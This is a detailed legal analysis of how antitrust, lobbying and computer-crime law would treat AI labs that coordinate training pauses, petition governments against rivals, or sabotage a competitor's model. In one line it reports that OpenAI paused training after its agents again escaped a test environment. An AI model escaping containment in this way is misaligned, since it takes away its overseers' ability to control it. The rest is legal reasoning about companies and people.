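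The NCAA, which runs American college sports, had limited how many football games each college could show on television. The Court did not apply the per se rule, because the members of a league must agree on some rules before there are any games to sell. It applied the rule of reason instead, and the NCAA still lost. AI labs can build and sell models without agreeing on anything, so that exception would not help A and B much. The Court also noted in that opinion that judges hesitate to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with. That point would help A and B more, because no court has yet judged a promise to stop training after a dangerous test result.

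Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in some market. The defendants may then show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have produced the same benefit. A and B together have 85 percent of American sales, so the plaintiff could probably show the required harm. As a less restrictive arrangement, it might suggest that each company test its own models and publish the results.

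Courts also apply the rule of reason to ancillary restraints, which are restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. In a 1985 case, an appliance shop and a building-materials shop had put up a shared building, each promising not to sell the other's goods. The appeals court used the rule of reason because neither shop would have wanted to invest if the other could take its customers. If A and B opened a joint laboratory for testing unreleased models, they could similarly promise not to copy what they saw there. A promise to stop training altogether goes far beyond what the laboratory needs. David Lawrence's theory that a slowdown can be ancillary therefore works only if the slowdown is secondary to some larger project.

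### The engineers and the dressmakers

In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the defendant's ethics code forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work, and that buildings and bridges might endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

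The trial judge had rejected the society's defence without deciding whether price competition would make structures dangerous, and the Supreme Court approved. A and B might therefore lose even if they could prove their fears correct, because a court could refuse to hear the evidence. The Court also upheld a broad order barring the society from issuing any official opinion that competitive bidding was unethical, despite the society's objection that this violated its freedom of speech.

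Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with an agreement among frontier AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who are not customers, but he does not expect lawyers to rely on that. A 1993 appeals court decision gives some support for leniency. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had agreed with the Ivy League universities not to compete for students with larger scholarships, and the court said that the trial judge should have given more weight to the social benefits of spreading aid among needy students. But the universities also argued that their agreement widened students' choices, which is a benefit to competition, while a pause gives customers fewer choices, at least until it ends.

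The dressmakers' case concerned the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of clothing makers who designed original dresses and wanted to stop cheap imitations. Members refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. More than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings on whether a dress was a copy and circulated the names of shops that disobeyed. In 1936 its members made more than 60 percent of the women's garments that sold at wholesale for $10.75 or more.

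The Guild wanted to prove that the boycott was a reasonable response to piracy, but the FTC refused to consider the evidence. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld the FTC, adding that the boycott would have been illegal even if copying dresses were unlawful in every state. It compared the Guild to "an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and tribunals. The same description would fit a group of AI labs that set limits on training, inspected each other and cut off companies that broke the rules. Since 1985, the Court has generally applied the per se rule to boycotts only when the group has market power or controls something its target needs to compete. Leading labs that agreed to keep a rival from getting advanced chips might well meet that condition.

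### Pauses triggered by a dangerous model

The most detailed plan for a joint pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who proposed it in 2023. Felstead uses it to show how the legal risk changes with the design. It works in five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and stops work on similar models.
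3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

In the voluntary version, no developer promises anything, although the public may press them all to pause. Felstead sees little antitrust risk because there is no agreement. But the developers still need a way to tell each other about failures. If one developer paused every time another reported a failure, a plaintiff might claim that the two had an understanding.

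In the contractual version, A, B and the others sign an agreement to hire a tester, tell each other about failures and pause. Felstead considers the legal risk high because competitors would be promising each other to limit what they develop and sell. Notification, inspection and penalties for cheating would make such a pause work, but they would also be evidence against the participants, since they would prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

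The audited version is meant to avoid a contract between competitors. A and B each sign separately with the same outside auditor, and each promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure at either company. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but B's failed test would still stop A's work. Separate contracts also do not always help. In 2000 an appeals court ruled against Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers one by one not to sell their best products to discount warehouse clubs. Each maker had wanted assurance that its competitors would do the same, and the court treated the separate promises as an agreement among the makers.

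A and B could lower their legal risk if each promised the auditor only that it would pause its own failed models. But A would then have to stop after a failure while B kept selling to A's customers, so A would still fear losing $20 billion.

Felstead also asks whether the auditor could qualify as a standards body. A 2004 law requires courts to judge standard-setting by such bodies under the rule of reason. That protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it, so it would help the auditor more than it would help A and B.

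OpenAI has already promised in its charter to stop competing with a safer project that is close to building AGI and to start helping it, a commitment known as stop-and-assist. OpenAI could stop without any agreement, but Felstead points out that a rival would presumably have to accept the help. The terms might then amount to an agreement to restrict output. He adds that the charter does not define which project would qualify, so the promise may never take effect.

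### Joint action against copying

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began using it to share information about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. American labs have accused Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fake accounts. If A and B are members and C is copying their models, Section 1 of the Sherman Act may limit how A and B can respond together.

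A and B can probably tell each other which accounts look suspicious and what the queries have in common, if each then decides for itself whom to ban. They would be much closer to the dressmakers' boycott if they agreed that anyone caught copying one member's model would lose access to every member's, and closer still if they refused to deal with cloud companies that offer C's models. The risk depends on details the public cannot see, because the Forum has published very little about how its members exchange information, as Felstead notes.

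The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts companies from antitrust law when they share cyber threat indicators, such as the technical traces of an attack, or help each other stop attacks. However, its definition of a threat excludes conduct that solely violates consumer terms of service, and distillation through ordinary accounts may fall under that exclusion. Congress also let the law lapse for some weeks in 2025 and then renewed it only for short periods, so companies cannot rely on it for a permanent arrangement.

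Project Glasswing raises fewer problems. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, from the general public. It gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. A company may generally choose its own customers, and output probably rose because the partners gained access to a model they had lacked. Because Google also competes with Anthropic, the partners should not vote on which competitors get access, and Google should not promise to hold back a similar model of its own. An excluded lab could claim that the project is a boycott, but it would have to show that the partners had agreed to exclude it and that it needed access to compete.

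### The subscribers' lawsuit

The subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

The plaintiffs claim that the agreement largely took shape on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They say it began with the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July. Employees of the labs signed that statement, although Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* says the labs themselves did. The plaintiffs would therefore have to show that Amodei and the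 other senior signatories were committing their companies.

Almost all the evidence in these reports is public, but that doesn't make an agreement lawful. The cinema manager's letter shows that an open invitation followed by compliance can be enough to establish one. The reported statements of support are difficult for the plaintiffs because they do not set a date, a limit on computing power or a penalty for going faster. Altman also wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs can present this as a decision to go ahead together, and OpenAI can answer that any company can work on its own safety without an exemption.

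Later events could support either side. OpenAI paused some training in late September, and Anthropic then postponed its next training run. The plaintiffs might call this compliance with the agreement, while OpenAI could point out that its agents had just escaped from a test environment again. The subscribers must also prove that they received worse models than they would have without the agreement, which is hard while all four companies keep releasing new ones.

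Both sides accept that AI is dangerous. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies govern its safety. According to Tom's Hardware, his clients call Amodei's plan a shortcut that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026) reports their further argument that competitors are not allowed to decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. This is essentially the rule from the engineers' case, and under it the plaintiffs could win without disputing anything Amodei has written about the risk.

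SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case by invoking arbitration, a private procedure that companies often require in customer contracts. The subscribers opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton reported on 16 November that the judge had refused SpaceXAI's request. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything.

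### Asking for clearance first

Before signing, A and B could request a business review letter, as the Chamber's panellists suggested. The Justice Department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter would make prosecution very unlikely, although other plaintiffs and foreign authorities could still act. In April 2020 the department took less than a week to clear a plan by five medical suppliers to work with the government on distributing masks and other protective equipment. However, that plan was meant to increase supply, whereas A and B would be asking to reduce it.

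In 2000 the Justice Department used a review letter to approve the exchange of cybersecurity information among electricity companies. A 2014 joint statement on cyber threats extended similar reassurance to other industries, and Congress added a statutory exemption in 2015. Full protection thus took fifteen years, and it covered only the sharing of technical information. An AI company that believes a rival is months from finishing a dangerous system could not wait that long.

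The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers stronger protection to joint research. Courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason, and if the companies notify the government in time, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. In the earlier example of subscribers who lost $480 million, A and B would owe that amount instead of $1.44 billion. Felstead expects the act to cover much joint safety testing but doubts that it covers pauses. It excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of products, and most agreements that restrict the parties' research outside the venture, as a training pause would. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and remain open to review.

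Companies have also lacked general guidance since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In those guidelines, issued in 2000, the agencies had promised to leave most collaborations alone if the participants had no more than 20 percent of the market. A separate safe zone covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. A and B's combined 85 percent would exceed the market-share limit, and a pause that included every leading lab would leave no independent competitors to meet the research condition. Restoring the old guidelines would therefore do little to protect a pause. The agencies opened an inquiry in 2026 into what should replace them, and several submissions included requests to protect AI safety work, according to Felstead.

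Companies could also seek an antitrust exemption from Congress. The Law Reform Institute drafted a bill in 2025 that would exempt the exchange of "information or assistance" about frontier model risks, while letting the government seek court orders against anticompetitive conduct. Felstead sees considerable merit in the bill. Its wording fits shared test results much better than a joint decision to stop training, so A and B might still argue in court over whether a pause counts as "assistance".

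In 2026 some senators tried to add antitrust protection for AI companies to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. They secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. To protect a pause fully, an exemption would have to cover limits on development as well as conversations, and state antitrust law as well as federal. The kind of waiver Amodei requested might cover neither development limits nor state law. A government-sponsored agreement under the Defense Production Act is another possibility, but it requires officials to take part.

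### The European car-emissions cartel

An agreement between A and B would also affect European customers, and EU law explicitly bans agreements that limit "technical development". The European Commission applied this rule to carmakers in July 2021. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings for more than five years about cleaning diesel exhaust with AdBlue, a liquid that breaks down nitrogen oxides. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should travel before a refill. Each company then knew that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it.

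The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler, which had reported the cartel, paid nothing. The Commission had never before punished a cartel for restricting technical development alone, without price fixing or market sharing, and it reduced the fines by 20 percent because the case was new. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a common design for the AdBlue filler neck and joint work on dosing software.

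A and B would have a much better motive than the carmakers, who were holding back a cleaner product, because they would be holding back one they considered dangerous. But they would still have agreed to limit technical progress. EU law could excuse them if the agreement brought benefits that customers shared, went no further than necessary and left substantial competition in place. The last condition would be the hardest to meet if their combined share of the European market were also about 85 percent.

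The British rules are somewhat more promising. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority said that when it assessed agreements to fight climate change, it would count benefits to everyone in the country, including people who never buy the product. If it took the same approach to AI, A and B could count the lives a pause might save. They would still have to leave some competition between them and prove that the danger was real.

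## Asking governments and courts to restrict rivals

A company could avoid much of the legal risk of a deal with a rival by asking the government to limit both companies. Congress can restrict competition in ways that companies cannot, and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, protects companies that ask Congress to do so.

### The railroads and the coal mines

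The U.S. Supreme Court case *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961) arose from competition over long-distance freight. Twenty-four railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign for tighter laws on heavy trucks and stricter enforcement of existing ones. The firm made its publicity look like the independent opinion of citizens and civic groups. After the governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier truck loads, 41 truck operators and their trade association sued. The trial judge found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors and ruled the campaign illegal.

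The Supreme Court accepted the finding about the railroads' purpose and ruled for them anyway. It reasoned that the Sherman Act governs private business, so a restriction that comes from a valid law does not violate it. Officials also need to know what people want, and the Constitution protects the right to petition them. The Court thought this right could not depend on the petitioner's motives, because people often lobby to gain something at a competitor's expense, and they supply much of the information that governments need. The Court disapproved of the disguised publicity, which the truckers had also used, but held that the Sherman Act does not regulate political ethics.

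Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule in United Mine Workers v. Pennington. Phillips Brothers, a small coal company, claimed that the miners' union and the large coal operators had conspired to drive small mines out of business. Among other things, they had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies that sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer. A jury awarded Phillips $90,000 before trebling, but the Court ordered a new trial. It held that joint lobbying is lawful even as part of a wider scheme that breaks the law, and that Phillips could not collect damages for the Secretary's decision. This protection did not cover the union's alleged private agreement to impose wages that small mines could not afford.

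Suppose A's contracts with data-centre operators cost B $2 billion in profit, and a licensing law that A lobbied for costs B another $5 billion. B can recover $6 billion, three times its loss from the contracts, but nothing for its loss from the law. The lobbying could still hurt A at trial, because the Court allows judges to admit evidence of it if it helps to show the purpose of A's other acts. For example, A's emails about using the licensing law to drive B out of business might persuade a jury that the contracts had the same aim.

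### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been lobbying for federal rules of this kind. In October 2026 its representatives showed members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the results and let independent evaluators examine the models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

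Under the bill, a model could be suspended only over a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend one. The government had made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that June, and the bill would make it harder to do so again.

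Under this bill, A could send its evidence about B to the Commerce Department but could not itself ask the judge for an order. B's lawyers would argue that a system still months from completion is not an imminent danger. The reported power covers a model's release or use, so an order might come too late if B's system escaped during training. C probably earns enough to fall under the bill, but a judge in Washington has no practical way to stop a training run in China.

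A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, had been introduced in the House that summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A company that mainly wanted to shut down its rivals would have little reason to write the weaker bill, although it might do so to prevent rules that would also bind it.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, lists state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. By the end of November Amodei wanted states to be free to pass stricter rules.

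### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Ferguson and Gomez objected that an antitrust waiver would let the leading companies shape the rules for everyone else, and the same objection applies to these bills. Anthropic answers it with size thresholds. Baker Botts reports that the framework behind the bill covers only developers of the largest models, and only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget would be exempt, while B would face the same duties as A.

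This answers only part of the objection. A challenger with a $1.2 billion research budget and no customers would be covered, and such a company is more likely to overtake A than a small one. Equal treatment can also favour the leader. If Congress froze the computing power allowed for new training runs while A had the best finished model, the freeze would bind both companies but could preserve A's lead. Congress can weigh these problems when it votes, but under Noerr, B could not base an antitrust suit against A on them.

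Companies can also spend money to elect politicians who support the rules they want. Federal law forbids corporations to donate directly to candidates for Congress, but a 2010 Supreme Court decision lets them spend as much as they like on independent campaigning. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

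Even close ties to politicians do not remove the antitrust protection. In City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising (1991), the dominant billboard company in Columbia, South Carolina, was friendly with city officials, and the city restricted new billboards soon after a competitor arrived. The Supreme Court ruled for the dominant company. Bribery is still a crime under other laws.

### Petitions that only pretend to seek a decision

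In Noerr the Court made an exception for a campaign that is "a mere sham" to cover direct interference with a competitor's business. In Omni it clarified that a sham uses the process of government, rather than its outcome, as a weapon. The Court gave the example of a company filing frivolous objections to a competitor's licence application, expecting to lose but hoping to cause expense and delay. A licensing system for AI would give A many opportunities to do this.

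In the U.S. Supreme Court case *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), a group of trucking companies had allegedly agreed to oppose almost every application by their competitors for new operating rights, whatever its merits. They allegedly paid for this from a joint fund and made sure their competitors knew about it. The Court confirmed that the right to petition covers agencies and courts, but it sent the case to trial because a pattern of baseless, repetitive claims can show that companies are abusing the process.

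In 2017 the FTC sued the drug company Shire ViroPharma over a similar tactic, alleging that it had made 43 filings with the Food and Drug Administration and brought three lawsuits to delay generic versions of one of its drugs. The FTC lost because the conduct had ended years earlier, and the courts never decided whether the filings were a sham. A would face little legal risk if it objected to B's licence on good evidence, but if it objected to every application B made, including routine renewals, B could use the pattern as evidence against it.

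### False statements to officials

Lying to win a political argument does not violate the Sherman Act, but the Court warned in California Motor Transport that misrepresentations lose their protection when an agency or court is deciding a particular case. Many lobbying efforts fall between the two. If A asks the Commerce Department to restrict chip exports to the whole of China, it is seeking a general policy, much as if it were lobbying Congress. If it asks the department to put C on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence, officials must judge one company on the evidence. But C gets no hearing first, so a court might still treat the request as political.

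An executive at A who knowingly lies to a federal agency about something that matters to its decision commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. If A's researchers put the chance that C's system will escape at 5 percent, its lobbyists should not tell the department that escape is certain.

Misleading an official body can also violate European antitrust law. The drug company AstraZeneca gave European patent offices misleading information to extend its protection for Losec, an ulcer medicine. The EU's courts held that this was an abuse of its dominant position and left it with a fine of €52.5 million.

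### Private standards and boycotts

The protection covers requests to the government, so A would take a legal risk if it turned to a private organisation instead because that organisation could act faster. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) illustrates the risk. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members were to vote on approving plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. They spent more than $100,000 on this and directed the voters with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

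A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, or $11.4 million after trebling, for sales lost because the code did not approve its product. The Court refused to protect Allied Tube because the association had no official authority and its members included competitors with money at stake. It did so even though the jury had found that Allied Tube genuinely believed, at least in part, that plastic conduit was unsafe, and there was some scientific reason to worry about toxic fumes in a fire. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in 1984 and all buildings in 1987.

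If the frontier labs set up a body to write AI safety standards, insurers and cloud companies might refuse to deal with anyone who failed them. A would not be protected if it filled the meeting with its own supporters to pass a test designed to exclude B. A would be much safer if independent experts wrote the test and B had a fair chance to object, since the Court accepted that standards made this way can help competition.

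Companies also lose the protection if they pressure the government by restricting trade themselves. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), private lawyers in Washington, D.C. who represented poor criminal defendants at the government's expense had agreed to stop taking such cases until the city raised their pay. The city gave in. The U.S. Supreme Court held the boycott illegal even though its purpose was to change the law. In *Noerr*, by contrast, the railroads had asked for a law that would restrain trade.

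If companies A and B promise each other to stop training until Congress passes limits that bind everyone, they are still petitioning Congress, but their pause would be a private restraint that subscribers or the Justice Department could challenge. A could stop on its own and tell Congress why without making any agreement.

### Lawsuits meant to delay a rival

A lawsuit is also a petition, so A could sue to have a judge restrict B. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993) sets out when such a lawsuit is a sham. A resort hotel in Palm Springs rented videodiscs to its guests, and eight film studios sued it for copyright infringement and lost. The hotel argued that the studios had never believed in their case and had sued only to suppress a competitor.

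The Court created a test with two steps:

1. The lawsuit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
2. Only then may a court ask whether the lawsuit concealed an attempt to hurt a competitor through the legal process itself, such as by causing expense and delay.

The hotel failed at the first step because other courts had decided similar copyright questions in the studios' favour, which made suing reasonable. The studios therefore did not have to reveal their private motives. The Court added that a winning lawsuit is never a sham, and that a company may bring a new kind of claim if a reasonable person could see some chance of success. A plaintiff who does prove a sham must still prove the antitrust violation itself. Under this test, A's internal messages about slowing B down would not affect its protection as long as A had a plausible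 case.

Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the test too generous, because a company might have some chance of winning a lawsuit that is worth filing only because it also injures a competitor. Nicholas Hakun (2022), in *Strategic Litigation and Antitrust Petitioning Immunity*, similarly argues that courts protect sophisticated companies that sue partly to win and partly to do damage through the lawsuit itself. He proposes that courts examine the company's specific intent and whether it sacrificed profit by suing. He also notes that law professor Tim Wu would overrule Noerr altogether.

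A lawsuit by A would be an unusual example of the conduct that worries Hakun. Suppose A spends $50 million on a weak but arguable trade-secret case against B and hopes to win $10 million. For an ordinary company, the $40 million difference would suggest a predatory purpose, but A might gladly pay it for six months' delay because it believes the delay could save lives. Under the present test, A would never have to explain the difference.

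### Could A sue B for building dangerous AI?

In November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. They asked the court to freeze frontier AI development. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building new AI models*, they allege that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including their computers, and they cite recent cyberattacks involving AI. Their wording closely resembles California's legal definition of a nuisance, which normally covers things like pollution and noise.

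A rival could try to bring the same kind of case. To sue under the unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the conduct it complains about. If B saved money by skipping safety tests and used the savings to take A's customers, A could point to its lost sales. The law allows only court orders and the return of money, not damages, but A would want an order anyway.

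A would then have to show that B had done something the law forbids. In 1999 the California Supreme Court limited what counts as "unfair" when one competitor sues another. The conduct must violate antitrust law or its spirit, or threaten to do so, and training a dangerous model does not. A would therefore have to rely on the part of the statute that covers business practices that break some other law, and argue that B's training is a nuisance. No court has accepted that argument for a model that has not yet harmed anyone.

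If training frontier models is a nuisance, A is creating one too, and B could ask the judge to stop both companies. Anthropic, which has warned of these dangers more than most labs, is one of the five defendants in the San Francisco case. A would have to prove that B's system was much more dangerous than its own, using information that B keeps secret, though A's lawsuit might force B to disclose some of it.

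The antitrust risk of bringing such a case depends partly on the outcome of Public Citizen's case. While the legal theory remains unsettled, A could probably argue that a reasonable litigant might win. If California's appeals courts rejected the theory and A then used it against B without any new argument, B could argue that the lawsuit was baseless and ask the court to examine A's motive for suing.

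## Criminal liability for sabotaging a rival's systems

If a company attacked a rival's computers, prosecutors would probably start with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The act protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every machine connected to the internet. Such an attack might also count as monopolization.

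Suppose B has spent $400 million on a training run. On an executive's orders, an engineer at A breaks into B's cluster and corrupts the half-finished model. The table lists the federal crimes prosecutors would consider and the maximum prison sentence for a first offence of each. The first four are in the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, which contains the CFAA.

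| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access | Intentional access without permission that yields information | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| Intentional damage | Knowingly sending code or a command, and intending the damage | 10 years if losses reach $5,000 |
| Reckless damage | Intentional break-in, then reckless damage | 5 years if losses reach $5,000 |
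| Threat to damage a computer | Intent to extort money or another thing of value | 5 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner, knowing that the owner will suffer | 10 years |
| Wire fraud | A scheme to obtain money or property by deception | 20 years |
| Hobbs Act extortion | Obtaining property through force or fear | 20 years |
| Sabotage of national-defence material | Intent to obstruct the national defence | 20 years, or life if someone dies |

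### Access, damage and Van Buren

The break-in alone would be a crime if the engineer obtained any information from the cluster. The maximum prison term rises from one year to five if the purpose was commercial advantage, if the information was worth more than $5,000, or if the intruder meant to commit another crime or civil wrong. The five-year maximum would apply even if A had no commercial purpose, because the engineer broke in to damage the model.

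Corrupting the model is the more serious offence. The act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems, so altering a few model weights would count even if every machine kept running. Losses include the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and B would probably spend the required $5,000 on that within an hour. The ten-year maximum also applies without that loss if the attack affects ten or more computers, threatens public safety, or damages a computer used for national defence. The maximum rises to 20 years for recklessly causing serious injury and to life for recklessly causing a death. Attempts carry the same maximums, so good backups at B would not protect A's engineer from them.

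A could instead pay one of B's own employees. The Supreme Court made part of this conduct harder to prosecute in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use for his work. The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. It held that people exceed their authorized access only when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, and that their reason for looking does not matter. It did not decide whether a written policy can put a file off limits or whether a technical barrier such as a password is needed.

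After Van Buren, an employee who copied files from a folder that B had opened to him would probably not violate the CFAA, though he might be stealing trade secrets. An employee who deliberately damaged the model would still violate it, because the intentional damage offence requires unauthorized damage, not unauthorized access. Michael Thomas, who managed computer systems for a Texas software company, deleted hundreds of its backup files before he resigned in 2011. He argued that deleting files was part of his job. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017 because nobody had authorized him to delete files to harm the company.

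Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. The policy covers testing designed to avoid harm, so a company could not use it to excuse an attack on a rival's model.

### Conspiracy, theft, fraud and threats

A's staff could commit a crime long before anyone touched B's cluster. Under the general conspiracy statute, an agreement to break federal law becomes a crime once any member takes a step towards carrying it out, even a lawful one such as renting a server. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Each conspirator can also be guilty of foreseeable crimes that the others commit to advance the plan. To withdraw, an employee would have to do something definite, such as telling the others or the police.

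If the engineer also copied B's weights or training methods, prosecutors could add a charge of trade secret theft. They would need to show only that the theft was meant to benefit someone other than B economically. A's competition with B would support that, even though A would probably claim that it wanted to study the danger and not to profit. A company can be fined up to three times what the stolen secret is worth to it, including the research costs it avoided. If B's methods would have cost A $2 billion to develop, the maximum fine would be $6 billion. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China.

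Wire fraud carries a longer sentence but covers only schemes to obtain money or property. In Kelly v. United States (2020), the Supreme Court threw out the fraud convictions of two New Jersey officials who had invented a traffic study to close lanes to a bridge and punish a local mayor, because that was not the aim of their lie. If A tricked B's staff into opening the cluster only to destroy the model, A's lawyers could make the same argument. A would not have that defence if it got chips meant for B by lying to the supplier about who was buying them. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), the Court held that obtaining property by lying can be fraud even if the liar pays full value for it.

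Threats are harder to prosecute federally. The main extortion law, the Hobbs Act, is a poor fit for a bare demand to stop training. In Scheidler v. National Organization for Women (2003), protesters had used threats and blockades to shut abortion clinics. The Supreme Court held that this was not extortion, because the protesters had deprived the clinics of property without obtaining any. A could rely on Scheidler because it would want to halt B's work, not take it over. The CFAA's threat offence covers any "thing of value", but a court might read it the same way. Prosecutors would have a much easier case if A demanded B's chips or a promise to sell A the company.

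State prosecutors could also bring charges, and a president can't pardon state crimes. They could use coercion laws such as New York's, or California's anti-hacking law, which carries up to three years in prison.

### If the rival supplies the military

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If B has such a contract, an attack on its systems might also violate the federal sabotage law, 18 USC 2155. The definition of national-defence material is very broad, covering livestock, standing timber and weapons as well as any article suitable for use in national defence. Whether model weights count as an article is untested, but the chips in a military data centre almost certainly do.

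Intent would be the main dispute. In 2012 three peace activists cut through fences at a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and painted slogans on a building that stored enriched uranium. A jury convicted them of sabotage, but an appeals court reversed the sabotage convictions in 2015 because the activists had not intended their actions to weaken the country's ability to wage war or defend itself, and could not have expected them to. The court contrasted this with blowing up a factory that makes weapons parts. If A destroyed a model that it knew the armed forces were using, its conduct would be much closer to the factory bombing than to the Oak Ridge protest, even if its purpose was to prevent a catastrophe.

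A stricter law applies during a war or a declared national emergency. The U.S. Code's *Destruction of war material, war premises, or war utilities* carries a maximum prison sentence of 30 years, and it covers attackers who had reason to believe that their act might obstruct defence activities. The United States has had national emergencies in force for decades, mostly as a basis for economic sanctions. Prosecutors could argue that one of these emergencies is enough for the law to apply, although A would reply that Congress did not mean sanctions to trigger a wartime sabotage law.

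### Who goes to prison, and when the company is guilty

A company is guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court approved this rule in 1909, in a case about a railroad whose managers had paid illegal rebates. Instructions to obey the law are not a complete defence. In 1972 an appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction after a purchasing agent at one of its hotels threatened to stop buying from a supplier that refused to contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. The hotel's manager had told him not to do this.

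A few researchers at A might sabotage B without approval because they believed B's AI would otherwise kill everyone. If they gave no thought to A's profits, A could argue that the rule does not apply because they were not trying to benefit the company. Prosecutors would answer that the researchers used A's tools and knew that A would gain customers. Because courts require only a partial intent to benefit the company, A would have to persuade a jury that the researchers had none.

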